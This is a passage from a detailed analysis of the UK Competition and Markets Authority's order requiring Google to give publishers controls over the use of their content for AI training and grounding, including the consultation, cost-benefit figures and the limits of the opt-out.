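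Most of the other duties apply only within Search. The page-level control, the engagement figures and the attribution rules cover only search generative AI features. Paragraph 2 also limits paragraphs 3 to 8 to AI outputs shown to people or organisations in the UK, although publishers in any country can benefit. Paragraph 9, the ban on penalising publishers, has no such limit. The CMA introduced it because publishers might fear that Google would lower their ranking in other countries if they opted out in the UK.

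The order's definitions are broader than those in the January draft. The draft covered AI products outside Search that offered "information retrieval capabilities". The final order drops that phrase and adds the models that generate the responses, so its wording could cover an image generator trained on Search Content. The CMA interprets the definitions somewhat more narrowly in its Interpretative Notes, which describe services that produce a substantial amount of generative output in response to user queries.

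The CMA can also move the boundary between Search and other products without changing the order. The order gives "general search" the meaning in the CMA's designation notice, "as revised from time to time". If the CMA revised that notice to include Gemini's search uses, those uses would appear to become search generative AI features, subject to the duties on page-level control, engagement figures and attribution.

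### The legal weight of the Interpretative Notes

The order is short, and much of the practical detail is in the Interpretative Notes. Sections 19 to 25 of the Act do not provide for these notes. The CMA publishes them under its own guidance to explain which conduct it expects would comply with a requirement and which would not.

Only the order binds Google, so departing from the Notes is not in itself a breach. The CMA accepts that Google may take a different approach if it can demonstrate that the approach complies with the order. Google still has good reason to follow the Notes, because it must report to the CMA how far it has applied them, and the CMA can investigate a suspected breach of a conduct requirement under section 26.

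Some of the Notes extend the apparent meaning of the order, such as the one that counts fine-tuning as "training" under paragraph 3. Google could in theory argue that fine-tuning is not training, but this would be awkward because fine-tuning also adjusts a model's parameters, and Google has told the CMA that it can keep withheld content out of fine-tuning.

Other Notes are favourable to Google. The CMA does not expect Google to remove content that it added to its search models before a publisher opted out. Google may also acquire withheld content through open-source datasets whose creators obtained it legally, even though paragraph 5.b forbids attempts to get round a publisher's choice by using other sources. A publisher could argue that the order itself is stricter, and a court would have to interpret the order. But the CMA would find it hard to penalise Google for conduct it had accepted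 in its own Notes.

The page-level control shows why it matters whether a rule is in the order or only in the Notes. In January the CMA put this control only in the draft Notes, so Google could have argued that a site-wide control was effective enough. The CMA then moved it into the order, which ruled out that argument and let the CMA set a separate starting date for the control.

The CMA can update the Notes as technology or other circumstances change, and sections 19 to 25 do not oblige it to consult first. This makes the Notes useful for a fast-changing product, but it also limits their use, because adding a duty that the words of the order could not support would avoid the public consultation that the Act requires for a new requirement.

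### Changing or ending the order

Section 19(2) lets the CMA vary the order by giving Google a revised notice. The Act treats varying the order as imposing it, so the CMA must again consult, consider consumer benefits and ensure that the requirements are proportionate and of a permitted type. Section 22 lets the CMA revoke the order, but it must hold a public consultation first.

Section 25 obliges the CMA to keep under review whether to impose, vary or revoke a requirement, how far Google is complying, how effective the requirement is, and whether to take enforcement action. The Act sets no timetable for these reviews. It also does not require a particular result, so the duty gives publishers no right to a stronger order.

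The CMA has already identified developments that could lead to changes. If the industry adopts a different technical standard for opting out, the CMA will consider whether the directory-level and page-level controls remain appropriate. It will also watch the growth of AI agents, which could change how Google uses publishers' content.

Copyright policy could also be a reason to vary the order, because the UK government is still deciding how copyright should apply to AI. The Computer and Communications Industry Association warned in its consultation response, *Publisher Controls CR*, that Google might have to run duplicate or conflicting systems if the government chose a different kind of opt-out. The association doubted that adjusting the order later would solve the problem neatly.

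The CMA replied that the order addresses Google's position in search and is independent of copyright policy, but it promised to review the order if the two produced inconsistent results. It also changed the wording of the Notes, which kept the order further from copyright law. The draft Notes referred to publishers giving "consent" to the use of their content, a concept that Google said was unsettled in copyright law and outside the scope of the Act. The final Notes refer instead to publishers' decisions about whether to use the controls.

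Section 17 governs what happens to the order when Google's designation ends. The CMA can carry the order over to a new designation, with or without changes. The new designation can be for a similar or connected activity, which might matter if people move from search engines to AI assistants. If the CMA revokes the designation altogether, it can make only transitional arrangements to manage the effects. Under section 23, the CMA can still act on a breach that happened while the order was in force.

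## The consultation and the test of proportionality

Under section 24 of the Act, the CMA must consult publicly on a conduct requirement before imposing it. Between the January draft and the final order in June, Google accepted the basic idea of an opt-out. The argument then moved to how far the order should go, whether Google should run separate crawlers instead, and whether the benefits justified the costs.

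### How the proposal arose

According to the CMA's *Introduction to the consultation*, the Act does not require it to impose any particular rules on a designated firm. On 24 June 2025, more than three months before it designated Google, the CMA published a roadmap of possible measures to improve competition in search.

Outside pressure soon followed. Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, refers in its consultation response to a complaint it made on 30 June. Digiday's *Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince on why Google must 'play by the same rules'* reports that Prince flew to London in the autumn, shortly after the designation, to persuade the CMA that Google should completely separate its search and AI crawlers. Cloudflare provides millions of websites with security and other services, including tools for blocking crawlers.

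The CMA (2026) opened its consultation on 28 January with four draft requirements for Google Search. Three of them concerned the fair ranking of results, the ways in which people choose a search engine, and users' ability to transfer their data to other services. The draft on publishers addressed three concerns, which the CMA restated in its final decision:

- Choice: publishers had too little say over whether Google used their search content in its generative AI.
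- Transparency: they could not see clearly how Google used that content.
- Attribution: Google did not credit them effectively when its AI drew on their pages.

The evidence was strongest on choice, because Google's own documentation showed that no existing control separated AI answers from ordinary results. It was weakest on attribution, where Google complained that the CMA had offered no evidence of material problems with inaccurate attribution, only two publishers' responses on a related issue.

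Respondents to the consultation included news publishers and their trade associations, the BBC, travel companies such as Skyscanner and Trainline, technology firms, academics, consumer groups and a few individuals. Most supported the draft but wanted it stronger. The European Publishers Council said the draft's success would depend on whether publishers' choices were workable and enforceable, and the PPA, which represents magazine publishers, made a similar point. Gibson's *The CMA's consultation on Google search conduct requirements*, the response from the consumer group Which?, called the four proposals "important first steps". The technology trade association CCIA worried about the precedent the proposals might set for later investigations. Broad support from publishers is weak evidence that the order is proportionate, since they stand to gain from it and Google has to pay for it.

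The CMA also held roundtables, which SCiDA dates to February 2026. On 25 February, after several weeks of discussions with publishers, Google told the CMA it recognised that a control over grounding in Search and a clearer description of Google-Extended could be useful. On 18 March, Google (2026) announced that it was developing controls "to let sites specifically opt-out of generative AI features in Search". The announcement gave no launch date and did not mention training or control over individual pages. The CMA continued preparing the order while discussing Google's plans with the company.

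The CMA changed several of Google's proposed duties after the consultation. The most important change for the CMA's own duty to consult was the addition of a control over training and fine-tuning inside Search. Google had welcomed the absence of this control from the January draft and quoted section 24 in a footnote, apparently to remind the CMA that it could impose only what it had proposed. Section 24 offers some support for that reading, because it refers to the requirement that the CMA "proposes to impose". But a consultation would have little purpose if the CMA could not amend its draft afterwards. The CMA had discussed a fine-tuning control in the January document, many respondents asked for one, and Google argued against it in detail, so the CMA does not seem to have denied anyone a hearing.

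### The four parts of the test

The Act requires a conduct requirement to be proportionate but does not explain how to assess this. The CMA used a four-part test from its own guidance, under which a proportionate requirement:

1. is effective in achieving its aim;
2. is no more onerous than it needs to be;
3. is the least onerous option, if the CMA has identified several that would be equally effective;
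4. does not produce disadvantages that are disproportionate to the aim.

The CMA set itself a broad aim, which was to let publishers make informed and meaningful decisions. This made it easier to show that an opt-out would be effective, because an opt-out can give publishers a real decision even if few of them use it.

Some respondents argued that publishers would have no real choice, because they could not afford to leave AI Overviews, which appear prominently and which searchers increasingly rely on. In January the CMA had accepted that opting out might carry material costs, and that these could grow if AI became more central to Search. In reply to the respondents, the CMA said that a few publishers expected to use the control or rely on it in negotiations, and that even a rarely used control would discipline Google.

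The CMA also expected people to keep relying heavily on ordinary links, citing Google's click data for June 2025 but removing the numbers. The American experiment by Agarwal and Sen is consistent with this, as links inside overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks. A publisher that opts out therefore gives up few clicks from the overview itself. It is less clear whether the publisher gains any, because Google can still write the overview from other sites' pages.

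The CMA argued that the order was no more onerous than necessary mainly by pointing to what it had left out. Publishers had asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, a special complaints procedure for attribution, and an independent audit at the start, but the CMA required none of these. It said it had seen no convincing case that it needed them to achieve its aim. Google thought the remaining duties went too far, especially on attribution, where it said it already had every incentive to credit its sources well.

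### Whether Google should use separate crawlers

The main alternative was to make Google use different crawlers to collect content for search and for AI. One version would have required separate crawlers for search indexing, for training and fine-tuning, and for grounding. A gardening magazine could then have allowed the search crawler and blocked the other two. Under the order, Googlebot copies the magazine's pages for every purpose, and the magazine tells Google which uses it refuses.

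Cloudflare (2026) made the fullest case for separate crawlers. It argued that the order leaves publishers dependent on controls that Google designs. With separate crawlers, a publisher could block access in advance with software of its choice. It could also see from its own records, rather than Google's reports, which crawler had visited and why.

Cloudflare also saw separation as a way to make competition in AI fairer. In December 2025 and January 2026, Googlebot reached about 1.8 times as many different pages on Cloudflare's network as OpenAI's GPTBot, 1.7 times as many as Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 167 times as many as Perplexity's crawler. Cloudflare attributed the gap to publishers' fear of losing their place in search. It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic already used separate crawlers for different purposes, and said Google could do the same simply by giving its crawlers different names.

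The figures show that Googlebot reaches more of the web than its rivals, but not how much of the difference comes from publishers' choices. Microsoft's Bingbot also serves a search engine, yet Googlebot reached more than three times as many pages. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, because its blocking tools would be more useful if Google's crawlers were separate. It campaigned publicly for separating them as soon as the consultation opened, in Palmieri and Hufnagel's *Google's AI advantage*.

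Many publishers agreed with Cloudflare, including the BBC, DMG Media and Guardian Media Group. The News Media Alliance, a trade association, called separation the most proportionate remedy, but Microsoft and the industry group Chamber of Progress called it disproportionate. Microsoft may have been thinking of its own crawler, Bingbot, which *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* lists among the crawlers that collect content for both search and AI training.

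The CMA concluded that separate crawlers and improved controls would be comparably effective. Its best argument was that separate crawlers would not stop Google from passing pages copied for search to its AI teams. The CMA would still have to forbid this and check Google's internal systems, as it must under the order. If the magazine blocked a crawler, it would know only that Google had not used that crawler to collect the page.

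This answers Cloudflare's argument about control better than its argument about visibility. Separate crawlers would give publishers some evidence of their own, and the order provides no substitute for it. The CMA accepted that publishers might gain extra data but said its aim did not require that data. The two remedies are therefore equally effective only for the CMA's chosen aim. Separate crawlers would have been more effective if the CMA had aimed to free publishers from dependence on Google's systems.

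The choice then depended on cost. Google called separation "an extreme structural remedy" and estimated its direct costs at more than £150 million a year, a figure the CMA rounded for publication. The estimate covered a second index, new systems for handling data, and extra crawling, computing and storage. Google said separation would also cost publishers, website hosts and others hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and that retraining its models would be a further cost. It warned that its forecasts were "directional only".

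The CMA made two rough checks of its own:

- Costs to websites: the CMA assumed that separation would increase crawling by 30%, because OpenAI's crawlers operated at about 30% of Googlebot's scale in July 2025. At 12 US cents per gigabyte, the extra data transfer would cost websites at least £25–50 million a year.
- Costs to Google: the CMA scaled up the electricity use of Common Crawl, which also crawls the web, and put the cost of the extra electricity at £30–45 million a year.

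Several publishers objected that the CMA had assumed Google would needlessly duplicate its infrastructure. Cloudflare had told the CMA that sites blocking the AI crawlers would see less traffic from Google, and that even sites admitting all of them would probably see little increase. The CMA answered that duplicated crawling alone could decide the comparison, even if Google shared the rest of its infrastructure.

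The CMA's figures support that answer. Together the two checks come to £55–95 million a year, more than the CMA's £40 million upper limit for the direct costs of the whole order. Separation would cost as little as that limit only if Google's own estimate were almost four times too high. The 30% assumption is the weak point, because OpenAI's crawling is only a loose guide to how Google would run a second crawler. Even so, the CMA was probably right that separation would cost more.

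Cloudflare has since tried to achieve separation by other means. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare pressures Google over AI crawling* reports that it plans to block multi-purpose crawlers from pages with advertising, starting on 15 September 2026. The block would apply by default to new customers and those on its free service. Because Googlebot is a multi-purpose crawler, a site that kept the default could lose its place in ordinary search, an outcome the order is meant to spare publishers.

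### How the CMA calculated the benefits

For the last part of the test, the CMA expected three benefits: more revenue for publishers, more web content for readers, and stronger competition in search and AI. It gave illustrative figures for the first two in its January document.

The CMA estimated publishers' revenue in two ways. It based the lower estimate on open display advertising, the banners and similar adverts that publishers sell through advertising exchanges. It based the higher one on news publishers' advertising income, scaled up to the whole web. For this scaling, the CMA treated news as 13% of the relevant content, because Ofcom, the communications regulator, had found that people spend about 10 minutes a day on news sites out of 77 minutes online outside the large platforms.

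The consumer figure is based on a 2014 study by Smaranda Pantea and Bertin Martens. They estimated consumer surplus, the value people get from online content beyond what they pay for it.

| | Publishers' revenue, lower estimate | Publishers' revenue, higher estimate | Value to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | £2.6 billion a year spent on open display advertising in the UK | £592 million in digital advertising income for UK news publishers in 2023 | £33–121 billion a year in consumer surplus |
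| Adjustments | Publishers receive 65%; subscriptions and other income double the total | Subscriptions and other income double the total; news is 13% of relevant content | People spend 29% of their online time outside the 12 largest platforms; prices updated to 2025 |
| Annual total | About £3.5 billion | Up to £9 billion | About £10–35 billion before the price update |
| Share that the order is assumed to support | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
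| Annual benefit | £6 million | £17 million | £26–94 million |

For publishers, 0.2% of the two totals is £7 million and £18 million. The CMA assumed no benefit in the first year and the same benefit in each of the next four, then discounted future amounts by 3.5% a year, the UK government's standard rate. That reduced the figures to £6 million and £17 million. Adding the consumer benefit gave a total of £32–111 million a year.

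The CMA compared this total with direct costs to Google of up to £40 million a year, most of them for building the opt-out. Google estimated that the transparency and attribution duties would cost no more than £3.5 million. The CMA thought the true costs would probably be lower, because Google could adapt existing controls such as nosnippet.

On these figures, the benefits do not exceed the costs in every case, since the £40 million cost is more than the low estimate of benefits, £32 million. The CMA also averaged the benefits over four years but the costs over five. Spread over five years, the benefits fall to about £26–89 million. To cover the £40 million cost, the order would then have to support about 0.3% of revenue and content at the low end of that range, or 0.09% at the high end. The CMA acknowledged that its cost estimate fell within the range of benefits, and relied on benefits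 it had not counted to conclude that they outweighed the costs.

The result depends almost entirely on the 0.2% revenue increase, which the CMA assumed rather than measured. It checked the assumption by working out how many lost clicks publishers would have to recover. About 28% of news publishers' traffic came from Google Search, excluding the Discover feed. If revenue rises in proportion to traffic, a 0.2% increase in revenue requires about 0.7% more traffic from Google. The CMA then compared this with the share of searches showing AI Overviews and the clicks lost on them. It removed those figures from the published document, so publishers and researchers cannot repeat this part of the check, although Google can do so with its own data.

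Public evidence gives a rough substitute. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside sites by about 16% across all searches. If the effect were similar in Britain, publishers would need to win back about 4% of the clicks they had lost. That seems modest, but neither the experiment nor the CMA's calculation shows that an opt-out would achieve it.

The consumer benefit is more doubtful, and it makes up more than four-fifths of the total. The CMA assumed that the order would support the viability of 0.2% of the web content that people in the UK view. But a publisher that gains 0.2% more revenue would not necessarily have removed 0.2% of its articles without that extra money. If most of that content would have existed anyway, readers gain much less than £26 million. The underlying data also date from 2011, although the CMA allowed for inflation and noted that the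 population and people's time online had since grown.

The CMA left out several benefits that could be large, such as a better-informed public, payments from Google to publishers, and stronger competition in AI. The argument that the order would strengthen competition in search itself is weak. KGI expected the CMA's whole package of proposals to change market shares in search only marginally, noting that Google Search and Chrome had lost less than 2% of their market share after comparable measures in the EU. The order could still help rival AI developers by ending an advantage that Google gets from search, but the CMA did not estimate the value of this.

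The CMA also considered the cost to people who use AI Overviews. If important publishers opted out, the answers might get worse, and the CMA accepted that even a few extra seconds per search could cost users millions of pounds a year in total. It judged the risk small because Google has a vast index to draw on and could pay for content it needed. The public version omits part of the evidence for this judgment.

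The final decision contains no new calculation, even though the CMA had by then added fine-tuning to the opt-out. The CMA said the extra costs were likely to be modest but removed part of its explanation from the published text. The remaining text gives some support, since Google told the CMA that it did not expect to need an additional control for fine-tuning.

Google's March announcement strengthened the CMA's case on cost, because a company that is already building an opt-out cannot easily argue that building one is too burdensome. But the announcement also makes it less clear how much the order itself adds. If Google would have introduced the opt-out anyway, the opt-out's costs and benefits result from Google's own decision rather than the order.

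In January, the CMA assessed the order against Google's existing controls, because a voluntary change without monitoring would not give publishers confidence in Google's practices. This is reasonable, especially as Google made its announcement in response to the CMA's proposals. Internal documents published in a US court case show that Google had been considering finer controls since at least April 2024, but it had not introduced them before the CMA intervened.

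### Google's objection to the figures

Google argued that the CMA had overstated the benefits because it had overstated publishers' dependence on Search. It mainly disputed the CMA's 37% figure for news publishers' referrals, objecting to the small sample and alleging "serious methodological errors", which it described in a confidential annex. It also cited Ofcom research in which search engines, social media and other online intermediaries together accounted for 29% of the time people spent on news.

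The Ofcom figure does not contradict the CMA's, because it measures how people divide their time, whereas the CMA measured where visitors to publishers' websites came from. The sample size is a fairer criticism, particularly since the order covers every kind of website and the CMA assumed that news publishers' traffic was typical of them all.

The CMA calculated the £6–17 million from revenue and the assumed 0.2%, so an error in the referral figure would not change that amount directly. But if Google supplied less of publishers' traffic than the CMA believed, the 0.2% would be harder to reach. If it supplied only half as much, publishers would have to recover about twice as large a share of their lost clicks, or roughly 7% on the American figures.

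Google also blamed publishers' losses on habits that had been changing long before AI Overviews. It cited a 2016 European Commission survey in which 47% of UK users who read news through search engines, social media and news aggregators did not click through to the articles. Such trends may well explain much of the long decline in publishers' traffic, but AI Overviews could still have caused a further loss. The trends also cannot explain the loss found in Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment.

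The CMA did not publish a detailed answer to Google's criticism of the 37% estimate. It replied that the benefits it had left out were probably larger than any overestimate of the kind Google alleged, and that it therefore did not need to gather more evidence. It also noted that some respondents thought the estimate was too low because it ignored businesses that benefit from web content without publishing it. The CMA accepted that it could not state the benefits precisely but still judged them "potentially very large".

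The CMA's reply is weaker than it needed to be. It answered a challenge to its data by citing benefits it had no figures for, when it could have asked more publishers for their traffic records. The low cost of the order is a better defence. Google had called the core controls achievable and was already developing one of them, so even fairly small benefits could justify requiring the controls.

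## The opt-out: what publishers can withhold and how

Paragraph 3 of the CMA's order requires Google to give publishers "effective controls" over four uses of their Search Content: training and grounding for AI features inside Search, and training and grounding for AI products outside it. DMG Media, Movement for an Open Web and some other respondents wanted the order to require explicit consent before Google used the content. The CMA kept to an opt-out, so Google may use a publisher's content until the publisher refuses, even if the publisher doesn't know about the controls.

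### Two controls for four uses

The order does not fix the number of controls. In its Interpretative Notes, the CMA expects two:

- **An amended Google-Extended**, the existing setting in a site's robots.txt file. It should cover all training, inside and outside Search, and grounding outside Search.
- **A separate control over grounding inside Search.** Publishers must be able to apply it to a directory and, from 3 March 2027, to a single page.

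The CMA widened the Google-Extended control to cover training inside Search, so Google did not have to build a third control. But this means a publisher cannot keep its archive out of Google's training without also withdrawing it from grounded answers in Gemini.

Google had described Google-Extended by listing the services it covered. In January the CMA objected that publishers could not tell how new services would be treated, and might suspect Google of choosing which services to include. The Notes therefore call for a definition based on whether a service produces substantial generative output, not on product names.

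Paragraph 5.a also requires the controls to "evolve in an appropriate way" as Google's AI does. Under the January draft of the Notes, Google was expected to extend the controls to new services as it released them. The final version also covers services still in development, because a control introduced only at launch would come too late to affect training.

This definition may not clearly cover AI agents. An agent that reads a restaurant's page and books a table might show the user very little generated text, so it could fall outside the description in the Notes. But the order itself covers any feature in Search that depends on generative AI, and Google would find it hard to argue that such an agent doesn't depend on it.

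### One news site, four choices

Suppose that the *Eastmere Courier*, an invented local newspaper, reports on its website that the council plans to close the town's swimming pool. A reader in the UK then asks Google whether the pool is closing. The newspaper has four choices:

| Controls the *Courier* uses | What Google must stop doing | What Google may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | Train its models on the report and ground answers in it, inside and outside Search |
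| Google-Extended only | Training its generative AI models on the report; grounding answers in Gemini and Vertex AI in it | Ground AI Overviews and AI Mode in the report |
| Search grounding control only | Grounding AI Overviews and AI Mode in the report | Train its models on the report; ground answers in Gemini and Vertex AI in it |
| Both | All four uses | Show the report in ordinary search results, with its extract |

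A newspaper might use only Google-Extended if it values its links in AI Overviews but does not want Google to use its archive to develop models. One that believes AI Overviews reduce its clicks, but hopes Gemini will bring it new readers, might use only the search control. With only that control in use, Gemini could still draw on the *Courier*'s report to answer a question about the pool.

If the *Courier* uses both controls, Google may still show readers an AI Overview about the pool, drawn from the council's website or a rival newspaper. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that Google warns site owners on the help page for its new search control that content from other sites may resemble theirs. The *Courier* would then lose its link without removing the overview. Opting out is most effective for exclusive reporting, where Google has no other page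 to draw on.

According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, sites that opt out receive no traffic from AI features in Search. The effect on ordinary features that Google places inside AI ones is less clear. Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI Search features means now* quotes a commentator, Shehata, who expects publishers that opt out to disappear from the Top Stories box when it appears inside an AI Overview, though Google had not confirmed this. The order helps publishers little here, because its specific protection against worse treatment applies to search results outside the AI features.

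The *Courier* would also find it hard to check whether Google had respected its choice. It could search for its own stories and look for links in the overviews, but it could not see what Google had used to train a model. The Knight-Georgetown Institute raised this objection to the CMA's proposals. It wanted controls to focus on results that publishers can observe, with detailed and continuing oversight of any controls over training, fine-tuning or grounding.

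### How fine-tuning came into the order

In January the CMA proposed giving publishers control over the use of their content for grounding in Search but not for training there, so they still could not have refused its use for fine-tuning.

Google defended this gap on two grounds. It said that fine-tuning did publishers no realistic harm, because answers based only on a model's training would often be out of date and tend to contain made-up facts. It also said that an opt-out could hurt the publishers that used it. Google uses fine-tuned models to interpret queries and rank pages as well as to write answers, so a model not trained on a publisher's pages might estimate their relevance less accurately. Google considered the distinction between "generative" and "ranking" models a false dichotomy, and said that separating them would force it to maintain duplicate models.

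Publishers answered that Google could get round a grounding opt-out by relying on fine-tuning instead. They also said fine-tuning was valuable to Google, so being able to refuse it would strengthen their negotiating position. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group disputed the technical objection, arguing that Google's generative and ranking systems were already distinct.

The argument about getting round the opt-out is fairly weak for news, because a model that Google fine-tuned last month cannot reliably report what the council decided this morning. That argument is stronger for content that changes slowly, such as recipes or gardening advice. The argument about negotiation applies to both kinds of content, because a publisher cannot charge for a use it has no power to refuse.

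Google then conceded to the CMA that it could exclude content withheld through Google-Extended from the fine-tuning of models used only to generate responses in its AI search features. The CMA then added training inside Search to paragraph 3. It accepted that the change might affect the quality of Google's models but expected no significant harm.

Google's concession may be narrower than the order. Google spoke of models used "exclusively" to generate responses, whereas the order covers "the models used to generate responses". If Google began using one model both to rank pages and to write overviews, the order would appear to cover that model but the concession would not. This could well happen, because Google told the CMA that models can evolve beyond their initial purpose.

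Paragraph 3 does not cover a model that only ranks pages, so Google may continue to train its ranking systems on the *Courier*'s pages after the newspaper has opted out. PPC Land reports that Google, on its help page, also reserves the right to use excluded sites' content for Search as a whole, for example to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages. Publishers have some interest in allowing this, since they want Google to understand their pages well enough to rank them.

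### Directories and single pages

Paragraph 4 requires the finer controls only for grounding inside Search. In January the CMA explained why publishers needed both levels. A directory-level control lets them easily withdraw a whole site or one part of it, such as the sports section or paywalled articles. A page-level control helps when the right choice differs from article to article. For example, the *Courier* might withdraw only an investigation that would damage its reputation if misquoted, or a story that a summary could largely replace.

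Google objected that page-level control would require it to crawl pages repeatedly, at a cost to itself and to publishers, and would make the experience confusing and inconsistent for users. It also doubted that withdrawing single pages would correct systematic errors in AI answers. To correct those errors, it preferred to rely on the many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it receives on AI Overviews.

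The CMA replied that it had seen no evidence that a page-level control would require more crawling. Google already offered similar precision through the nosnippet tag, and two respondents from the news industry said Google could add a comparable tag for AI. Google may be right about systematic errors, but the *Courier* may still reasonably want a page-level control to protect one sensitive article, even if doing so does nothing to improve AI Overviews in general.

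Google eventually accepted that page-level control was feasible if it had nine months to build it. Its remaining concern was that the industry might agree on a different standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has been discussing a common way for websites to state their preferences about AI. In the Notes, the CMA promised to reconsider paragraph 4 if another standard emerges.

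Respondents also wanted controls that were simple, quick to take effect, open to automation and compatible with other systems. Google said a duty to make page-level controls automatable, interoperable or fast-acting would be disproportionate. The CMA instead added the words "effectively and efficiently" to paragraph 4 and said it would discuss the details with Google before the control came into force.

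Those words leave it unclear how quickly Google must act. In January the CMA had suggested that Google might need to let publishers quickly block a single page through Search Console, but the final Notes do not mention this. A delay would matter little for a new article if the *Courier* could opt it out before publication, but much more if an AI Overview misrepresented a report already online, since most people interested in the story might have read the overview before Google processed the change.

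The CMA did not require page-level control for Google-Extended. In January it reasoned that rebuilding the control would be more onerous, and that publishers needed less precision outside Search because withdrawing too much content from Gemini would usually harm them less than withdrawing too much from Search. Google-Extended then covered only products outside Search. The CMA has since extended it to training inside Search, but the reasoning still mostly holds, because publishers do not lose clicks when Google leaves their pages out of a training run.

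### Why publishers did not get more controls

Many publishers wanted separate controls for training, fine-tuning and grounding. The BBC, Cloudflare and others said this would help publishers license their content, since they could sell permission for each use separately. Several respondents also asked for one control for AI Overviews and another for AI Mode.

Google's main argument against separating training from grounding outside Search was that it would encourage free-riding, because publishers could allow grounding to keep the traffic it brings but refuse the training that makes AI products possible. The CMA did not adopt this argument. It said its concerns outside Search were Google's ability to benefit from its position in search and the lack of clarity about Google-Extended, and that it had seen no evidence that splitting the control was necessary to address them.

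Within Search, the final order allows the combination that Google called free-riding. If the *Courier* uses Google-Extended alone, it refuses all training but can still appear in AI Overviews and receive clicks from them. Publishers must accept or refuse training and grounding together only for Gemini, Vertex AI and similar products.

The argument for separating AI Overviews from AI Mode was stronger. DMG Media and the Professional Publishers Association said publishers might feel obliged to stay in AI Overviews, which appear prominently in the results, and would then have to accept AI Mode as well. Google answered that Search was one integrated product and that the two features increasingly worked as a single experience, with users moving between them.

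The CMA accepted that separate controls could be effective but thought they might be more onerous for Google and too complicated for publishers. It had seen no evidence that its aim required them. The judgement is defensible, but the publishers' complaint closely resembles the one that led to the order, that they had to accept AI answers to keep an ordinary listing. Opting out also affects sites differently in the two features. A site that leaves AI Overviews can still appear in the list of links below, whereas in AI Mode the response fills the page.

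### What Google can still use after an opt-out

An opt-out from training applies mainly to future training. The CMA does not expect Google to remove content that it added to its AI search models before the publisher withdrew it. If Google had already fine-tuned a model on ten years of the *Courier*'s articles, it could keep using that model. The articles' influence should fade as Google replaces its models, although some may remain if Google builds a new model from an old one.

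The express allowance in the Notes covers only models inside Search. The result for Gemini is probably similar, because Google-Extended applies only to training future Gemini models. A publisher that objects to training therefore has a reason to opt out early. It loses much less by waiting to opt out of grounding, since it can withdraw from that at any time.

Paragraph 5.b forbids Google from getting round a publisher's choice by acquiring the same content from other sources. The CMA's example is paying another company to crawl a site that has opted out. The January draft of the Notes referred to paying a third party, whereas the final version refers to "knowingly" paying one. Google could therefore argue that it had complied if it bought a large collection of web pages without knowing that it included the *Courier*'s. The order prohibits only an "attempt to circumvent", which also suggests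 that Google's intention matters.

Open-source datasets, which are collections of text and other material that anyone may download, are a larger exception. AI developers often use them for training. Under the Notes, Google may reasonably acquire withheld content from such a dataset if the dataset's compilers obtained that content legally.

Many respondents objected that this would let Google ignore their choices. The Financial Times, the News Media Association and others pointed to datasets whose legality was unclear or disputed, or that had weaker legal protection. Guardian Media Group said that public availability did not entitle everyone to use the material for any purpose. Several publishers asked the CMA to bar Google from using opted-out content from any open dataset.

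The CMA refused to impose a general ban because the order concerns content that Google collects by crawling the web, and open datasets are available to everyone. This fits the order's legal basis, since Google's position in search gives it no advantage in obtaining a public dataset. A general ban would have held Google to a stricter rule than other AI developers for reasons unrelated to its power in search.

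The exception still weakens the training control considerably. Even if the *Courier* tells Google not to train on its archive, Google could download a copy of the same archive and train on that. The Notes also do not explain how Google should establish that a dataset's content was obtained legally, which may be difficult while it remains unsettled how copyright law applies to AI. The exception matters much less for grounding, because a stored copy of the web soon goes out of date, which makes it a poor source for an answer about this week's council meeting.

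### Which publishers and which readers the controls cover

Publishers anywhere in the world can use the controls, but only for AI outputs shown in the UK. The January draft defined a publisher as anyone who made content available to people in the UK through Google Search, and did not expressly limit the controls to outputs shown there. Google pointed out that this might have given an American website available in the UK control over AI answers shown to Americans.

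The CMA made the opt-out depend on the location of the person who sees the answer, rather than that of the publisher. It argued that publishers competing for the same British readers should have the same options, wherever they are based. Google already monitors where its users are, so it can apply the rule without much new technology. Under the Notes, Google can rely on the location that a person's device reports.

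For grounding, the effect of an opt-out can depend on where the reader is. If the *Courier* has opted out, Google must not use its report to ground an AI Overview for a French tourist in Eastmere, but the order does not prevent Google from using it to ground one for an Eastmere resident on holiday in France.

This limit matters little to a local newspaper but more to publishers with many readers abroad. The Guardian earns 38% of its revenue overseas, and The Independent earns about a quarter of its in the United States. The CMA cited these figures as evidence that British publishers earn most of their money at home. They also show that the order leaves a substantial part of some publishers' business unprotected.

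A national limit is harder to apply to training. Google trains a model before anyone asks it a question, and people in many countries may use the same model. To honour an opt-out for UK outputs, Google must either leave the content out of the shared model or run a different model in the UK. Leaving the content out is probably cheaper, and Google-Extended already works globally. The training control is therefore likely to benefit publishers worldwide, although the order does not require this. Google could more easily confine the grounding control to the UK.

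The CMA recognised that Google might face some extra cost if it limited the control over training inside Search to UK users, but expected the cost to be modest. Google could avoid part of it by offering the same controls everywhere.

### The ban on retaliation

Paragraph 9 forbids Google from trying to stop publishers using the controls and from penalising them for doing so. Its main example is ranking their content lower in ordinary search than that of publishers that have not opted out.

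This ban also covers rankings in other countries, because the UK limit in paragraph 2 does not apply to it. If the ban covered only UK rankings, a newspaper with many American readers could have good reason not to use the control.

According to the Notes, the ban means Google should not have ranking signals meant to push down publishers that opt out, or change the appearance of their results to reduce clicks. The *Courier* should therefore keep the extract under its headline, which removes the main disadvantage of nosnippet.

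The final version depends more on Google's purpose than the January draft did. The draft barred Google from making content appear differently in ordinary results "depending upon" whether the publisher had opted out, whatever the reason. The final Notes refer to adverse changes "the purpose of which" is to treat such content differently. This makes a breach harder to prove, because a publisher that sees its listing change cannot easily find out why.

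But the ban may extend beyond search results. Paragraph 9 introduces ranking with "for example", so the general prohibition on penalties is not obviously limited to Search. If Google offered the *Courier* worse advertising terms because it had opted out, the newspaper could argue that this was also a penalty. The Notes discuss only ranking and display, so this reading is uncertain.

Google may still do three things that could affect a publisher's decision or its position in search:

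- **Cause unintended changes in ranking.** The CMA accepts that Google may be unable to control every indirect effect of the controls on its ranking systems. For example, Google uses clicks to improve its results, so a page's position might move if an opt-out changed how often people clicked on it.
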